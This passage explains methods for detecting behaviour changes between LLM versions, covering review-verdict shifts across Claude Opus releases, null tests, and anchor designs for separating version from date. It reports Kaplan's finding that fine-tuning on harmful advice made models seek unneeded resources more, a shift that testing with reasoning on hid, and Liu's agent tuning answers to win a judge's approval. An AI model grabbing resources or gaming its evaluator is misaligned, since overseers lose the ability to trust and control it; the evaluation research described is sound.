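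The effect of the critiques doesn't depend on a version rating its own work. Across all 79 Opus papers from the two samples, the critique term was −35 points whether the raters were the Opus versions or GPT-6.1 Sol alone. When another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, keeping each technical point, the effect fell to 24 points, so most of it comes from the critiques' content and some from their tone.

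The rewritten critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the papers' text and found support for 83% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6. The later version seems to have listed many more weaknesses without adding many more unsupported ones.

The rater's contribution is less settled. When Guo showed the raters the paper as well as the critique, the scorer term on the 22 main-sample papers changed from 17 points more lenient to 14 points more severe. Whether Opus 5.5 is a harsher judge therefore depends on what it is shown, which complicates upgrading a judge between two rounds of testing.

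### Similar rankings, different verdicts

Guo also asked each version to give every paper a percentile from 0 (the weakest submission) to 100 (the strongest). On the 57 papers, the two versions' percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73, although their accept shares differed by 44 percentage points. The versions therefore ranked most pairs of papers in the same order but applied different thresholds for acceptance.

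Chance accounts for only part of the disagreement between the versions. Two runs of Opus 4.6 correlated with each other at 0.94, and two runs of Opus 5.5 at 0.87. These figures come from the main sample. If they also hold for the 57 papers, the correlation of 0.73 between versions rises to about 0.81 after correcting for noise. The remaining disagreement is a real version-by-paper interaction.

The rating scale helps explain how similar rankings can produce such different verdicts. In the main sample, Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above roughly the 42nd percentile, while Opus 5.5 did so above about the 52nd. The median percentile also fell, from 55 to 45. Either change alone would be modest, but together they moved most papers across the boundary between 2 and 3, which matters most because all 20 models used almost only those two ratings.

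The size of the gap therefore depends on how many papers lie near that boundary. It was 68 points in the main sample, 44 in the second batch and only 14 on a set of 21 older papers that had known decisions and that neither version reported recognizing. Likewise, if most requests in a refusal test are clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, a real change in caution will change the outcome for very few of them.

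### A rough version share

Guo does not divide the variance by source, but a rough division can be calculated from the eight accept shares in the table of conditions. This calculation uses rounded percentages and is not a finding of the study.

Averaged over the four conditions, Opus 4.6 accepted 81.5% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14.3%. The model version accounts for 90% of the squared deviations of the eight percentages, the condition for 6% and their interaction for 4%, calculated as in the warmth grid.

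Each percentage is an average over more than 20 papers, though, which removes most of the variation between papers and between runs. For a single accept-or-reject verdict, the total variance is 0.48 × 0.52, or 0.25. The version contributes the square of half the gap, (0.67/2)² = 0.11, which is 45% of the total. The condition contributes 3% and the interaction 2%. The remaining half comes from differences between papers, interactions between papers and the other sources, and variation between runs.

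Even 45% is too high for an ordinary upgrade, because it comes from comparing Opus 4.6 and 5.5, which are the first and last of five versions and also the most lenient and the most severe. Under the main prompt, the five versions accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of papers, in order of release. For a single verdict, the version share is 49% when only Opus 4.6 and 5.5 are compared, 27% when all five versions are included, and less than 1% when only Opus 5 and 5.5 are compared.

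The other companies' model lines are just as uneven. The accept share on 60 random papers fell by 53 percentage points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, though Flash is a separate Google product line, so that gap may include more than a change of version. OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29%. In six of Guo's 11 comparisons between consecutive generations, the accept share fell by 25 points or more, and in the other five it changed by 12 points or less.

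### Comparing a model with itself

A gap of 52 points hardly needs a careful error estimate, but most changes between releases will be smaller. Kaplan used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to study how small a change a character test can detect.

Kaplan first ran a null test, as Anand had done, comparing two independent samples of replies from an unchanged model as if they came from two versions. Kaplan repeated this for 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On questions measuring self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not require, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as many as chance should produce. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 for acceptance of human oversight and in none for refusal of harmful requests.

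The self-interest test had 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Like Miller, Kaplan treated each question as a cluster and calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. In the comparisons with the most overlap between paraphrases, this gave three times the variance of treating every reply as independent, so a model's 360 replies carried about as much information as 120 independent ones.

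Kaplan also split the noise in six of the self-interest comparisons by source. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of it, and the judge for 2% to 16%. The rest, at most 25%, came from real differences between models that varied from question to question. New questions would average out this interaction. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge does.

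Kaplan measured the judge's small share of the variance by having the same judge label the same replies again, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. This repeat test captures rating noise but can't show whether the judge treats one version differently. A second judge from another company detected the same main differences, which is better evidence that they don't come from the judge.

With 30 questions, the smallest change the test had an 80% chance of detecting was about 3 points for Qwen in its normal mode and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Qwen gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and Llama about 63%. Answers vary more when that rate is closer to 50%, so the same questions can detect smaller changes in one model than in another.

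### A change that one setting hid

After establishing how the test behaves when nothing has changed, Kaplan made changes of known size by fine-tuning each model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Kaplan used 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The reference was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so the comparison measured the effect of the harmful content rather than of fine-tuning in general.

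With its reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower after training on correct advice than before any fine-tuning. Someone who compared only the original model with the one trained on bad advice would have blamed the bad advice for all of the change.

Qwen can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The change in self-interested answers depended heavily on the setting. The figures are changes in the percentage of desired answers:

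| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a dose of 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found no change. The 90% interval for that comparison lies within 3 points of zero, so the result would even have passed as evidence of equivalence. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the desired answer 30 points less often, and the model's internal activations had moved 71% of the way to those of the fully harmful model on the trait closest to self-interest.

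A ceiling effect could explain part of this, since the reference model gave the desired answer 97% of the time with reasoning on. But it can't explain all of it, because the desired answers would have fallen by about 12 percentage points if the dose had shifted the log-odds as much as it did with reasoning off, and they fell by 1.2. Kaplan suggests that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again, or that the fine-tuning mainly changed direct answers because its examples contained no reasoning. In a separate run, only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the change at the 75% dose from 21 points to 5.

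In a crossed design, this is an interaction between version and reasoning setting, and testing only one setting cannot reveal it. The risk is that a company will test a new version with reasoning on, then shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, the average over seven traits fell by only 2.6 points after fully harmful training, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for self-interest and measured a fall of 12 points on them. Anyone who scans 20 traits for differences between two releases and picks the one that moved the most should expect some shrinkage when they retest it.

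Kaplan used two small models and deliberate doses rather than any provider's update, so the study shows how well the method works but not how much commercial releases change.

### Personality across product lines

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave 500 real user prompts to successive models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini lines and compared each reply with one from GPT-4o. For each trait, such as enthusiasm or complimenting the user, a language model chose the reply that showed more of it, or neither.

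The result is a number called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the fraction of prompts on which the judge chose one of the two replies. κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Here it equals twice the tested model's share of those choices, minus one. If the judge makes a choice on 60% of prompts and favors the tested model in 80% of those, κ is 0.6 and strength is 0.36. A strength of zero means the model shows the trait about as much as GPT-4o does, or that the trait rarely came up.

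Some traits, such as raising ethical considerations, stayed similar across the three model lines, while others, including the use of bold and italics, diverged. Compliments to the user converged to a similar level. Findeis and colleagues found the GPT line less stable over time than the other two.

The researchers computed their 95% intervals by resampling the observed votes. The intervals cover variation from the choice of prompts and from chance in the replies, because each vote compares a particular pair of replies. They don't cover variation from the system message, which did not vary, or from the judge, a single Gemini model that voted once on each pair. The researchers checked whether this judge treated Gemini models differently and found some effect, though not enough to change the overall findings. Another judge might still give different results.

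The intervals also describe each model's difference from GPT-4o, not the differences between successive versions. All the models answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis of the votes would estimate those differences directly and probably more precisely. In the Claude line, the first three models are versions of Sonnet and the last is Opus 4.7, so the final step changes the class of model as well as the version.

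Strength measures how consistently a trait differs, not by how much. Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 4 Maverick: Meta's public release and an experimental version that had competed on Chatbot Arena. For verbosity, the strength was 0.97 in favor of the experimental version. That version wrote the longer reply almost every time, but the strength would be the same whether its replies were 20% longer or three times as long.

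The experimental version was no longer available, so the researchers used stored replies from Chatbot Arena and generated new ones from the public version. Any difference in system message or sampling settings between the two collections would appear as a difference between the versions. Differences this consistent are unlikely to come only from the settings, but subtler ones could.

### When the name stays the same

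The provider of a hosted model can change which model a name refers to, and some names are meant to always point to the latest release. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. In long conversations, the ratio between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed by the second test.

A model's behavior can also change while its identifier stays the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in many equivalent forms and reports such a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks.

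Requests through a command-line client seemed to weaken Sonnet's preference for the option printed first by 0.057, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference. A tester who ignored the dates would have attributed this difference to the client. Huang split it into −0.091 for the passage of time and +0.034 for everything else, including the text that the client adds to each request. The interval for the second part includes zero, and the split is based on 11 matched groups, so Huang offers it only as a description.

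Huang found that Claude's client adds a short system text and a 369-character reminder even at its minimum setting, so Guo's one-line system message may not have been the only instruction that Opus received.

Changed answers alone do not show that a model has changed. Huang resent identical prompts to three models after days or weeks. The answers matched 97.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's average position on the dilemmas still moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its answers also matched slightly less often after about three days than after about 14, although the three-day figure comes from only 126 answers. Random variation between runs explains this pattern better than an update does.

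A claim about GPT-4o shows how weak the evidence for a hidden update can be. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used GPT-4o to judge an agent that kept adjusting its style of answer to win the judge's approval. Liu calculated a coefficient for how far habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The coefficient averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, which used the same procedure and the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o. Liu concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently.

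The two batches certainly differ, but it is an inference that a model update caused the difference. The eight runs on each date shared a day, a program and a third-party service that relayed requests to OpenAI, so they amount to one observation per date. An exact zero in every run also looks more like a fault than a change in the model's preferences. In another part of the study, GPT-4o's scores were all zero and Liu excluded them as a data artifact.

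Later results weaken the claim further. On 27 June, Liu repeated the procedure with the same snapshot through a different service, and the strong effect returned. Five runs averaged 1.25 and none gave zero. OpenAI could have changed the model and changed it back within weeks, but a problem with the first service is at least as likely. Liu's paper lists a test on OpenAI's official interface as completed in one place and as not attempted in another, so it doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

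### Separating version from date

Suppose a tester scores the old version for warmth in March, when it is new, and scores its successor in September. If D is the effect of everything that changed with the date, the observed gap is

(V_new − V_old) + (D_September − D_March)

D may include a change in the judge, the client's hidden instructions, the provider's default settings or the service itself. Each version appears on only one date, so no analysis of these scores can separate the two brackets, and more runs will only make the estimate of their sum more precise. This is the problem of one again, where date is the facet with a single level per version.

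An unchanged model can give different results on different dates. Kaplan ran the original Qwen in every session as a control, and its readings varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, although the weights were the same. A 3-point difference between versions measured on separate servers would therefore be weak evidence that the versions themselves differ.

The simplest solution is to interleave the calls by sending each question to both versions within minutes, in random order. Both averages then contain the same D, which cancels as the effect of a shared wording does. Guo collected all the reviews of every version within eight days, which leaves little time for a date effect, and certainly not enough for one of 50 points.

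Interleaving the versions on a single day does not rule out a version-by-date interaction, such as a fault that affects only one version's servers that day. Repeating the whole comparison on several days would reveal it. The mixed-effects model then needs the terms `(1 | date)` and `(1 | version:date)`, and the number of days limits precision just as the number of wordings does.

When the old version is no longer available, the tester needs an anchor, something that stays fixed and is measured when each version is tested, such as an open model whose weights the tester has saved. Suppose the old version scores 6.0 and the anchor 5.0 in March, and the new version scores 6.8 and the anchor 5.5 in September. The raw gap between versions is 0.8, but the anchor's score rose by 0.5 with no change in its weights, so the corrected gap is 0.3.

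The correction assumes that the date affected the anchor and the versions equally. It also adds noise, because the result depends on four averages instead of two. If each average has a standard error of 0.2, the raw gap has a standard error of 0.28 and the corrected gap 0.40. Running the anchor more times than the versions reduces the added noise, and the extra runs may be cheap if the anchor is an open model.

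Stored replies are a second kind of anchor. Their text cannot change, so if the judge gives them different scores in September, the judge or its instructions have changed. If their scores stay the same while the scores of new replies from the anchor model change, the cause is how the tester produced the new replies. Guo recommends that conferences run a similar check by rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled papers each time they adopt a new version.

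Testers need to prepare both anchors before the old version becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to a judge partway through a study, and testers can also lose access to a version under test. Saved replies will let a later judge compare the old version with its successors, but only on the questions, system messages and settings the tester used when collecting them.
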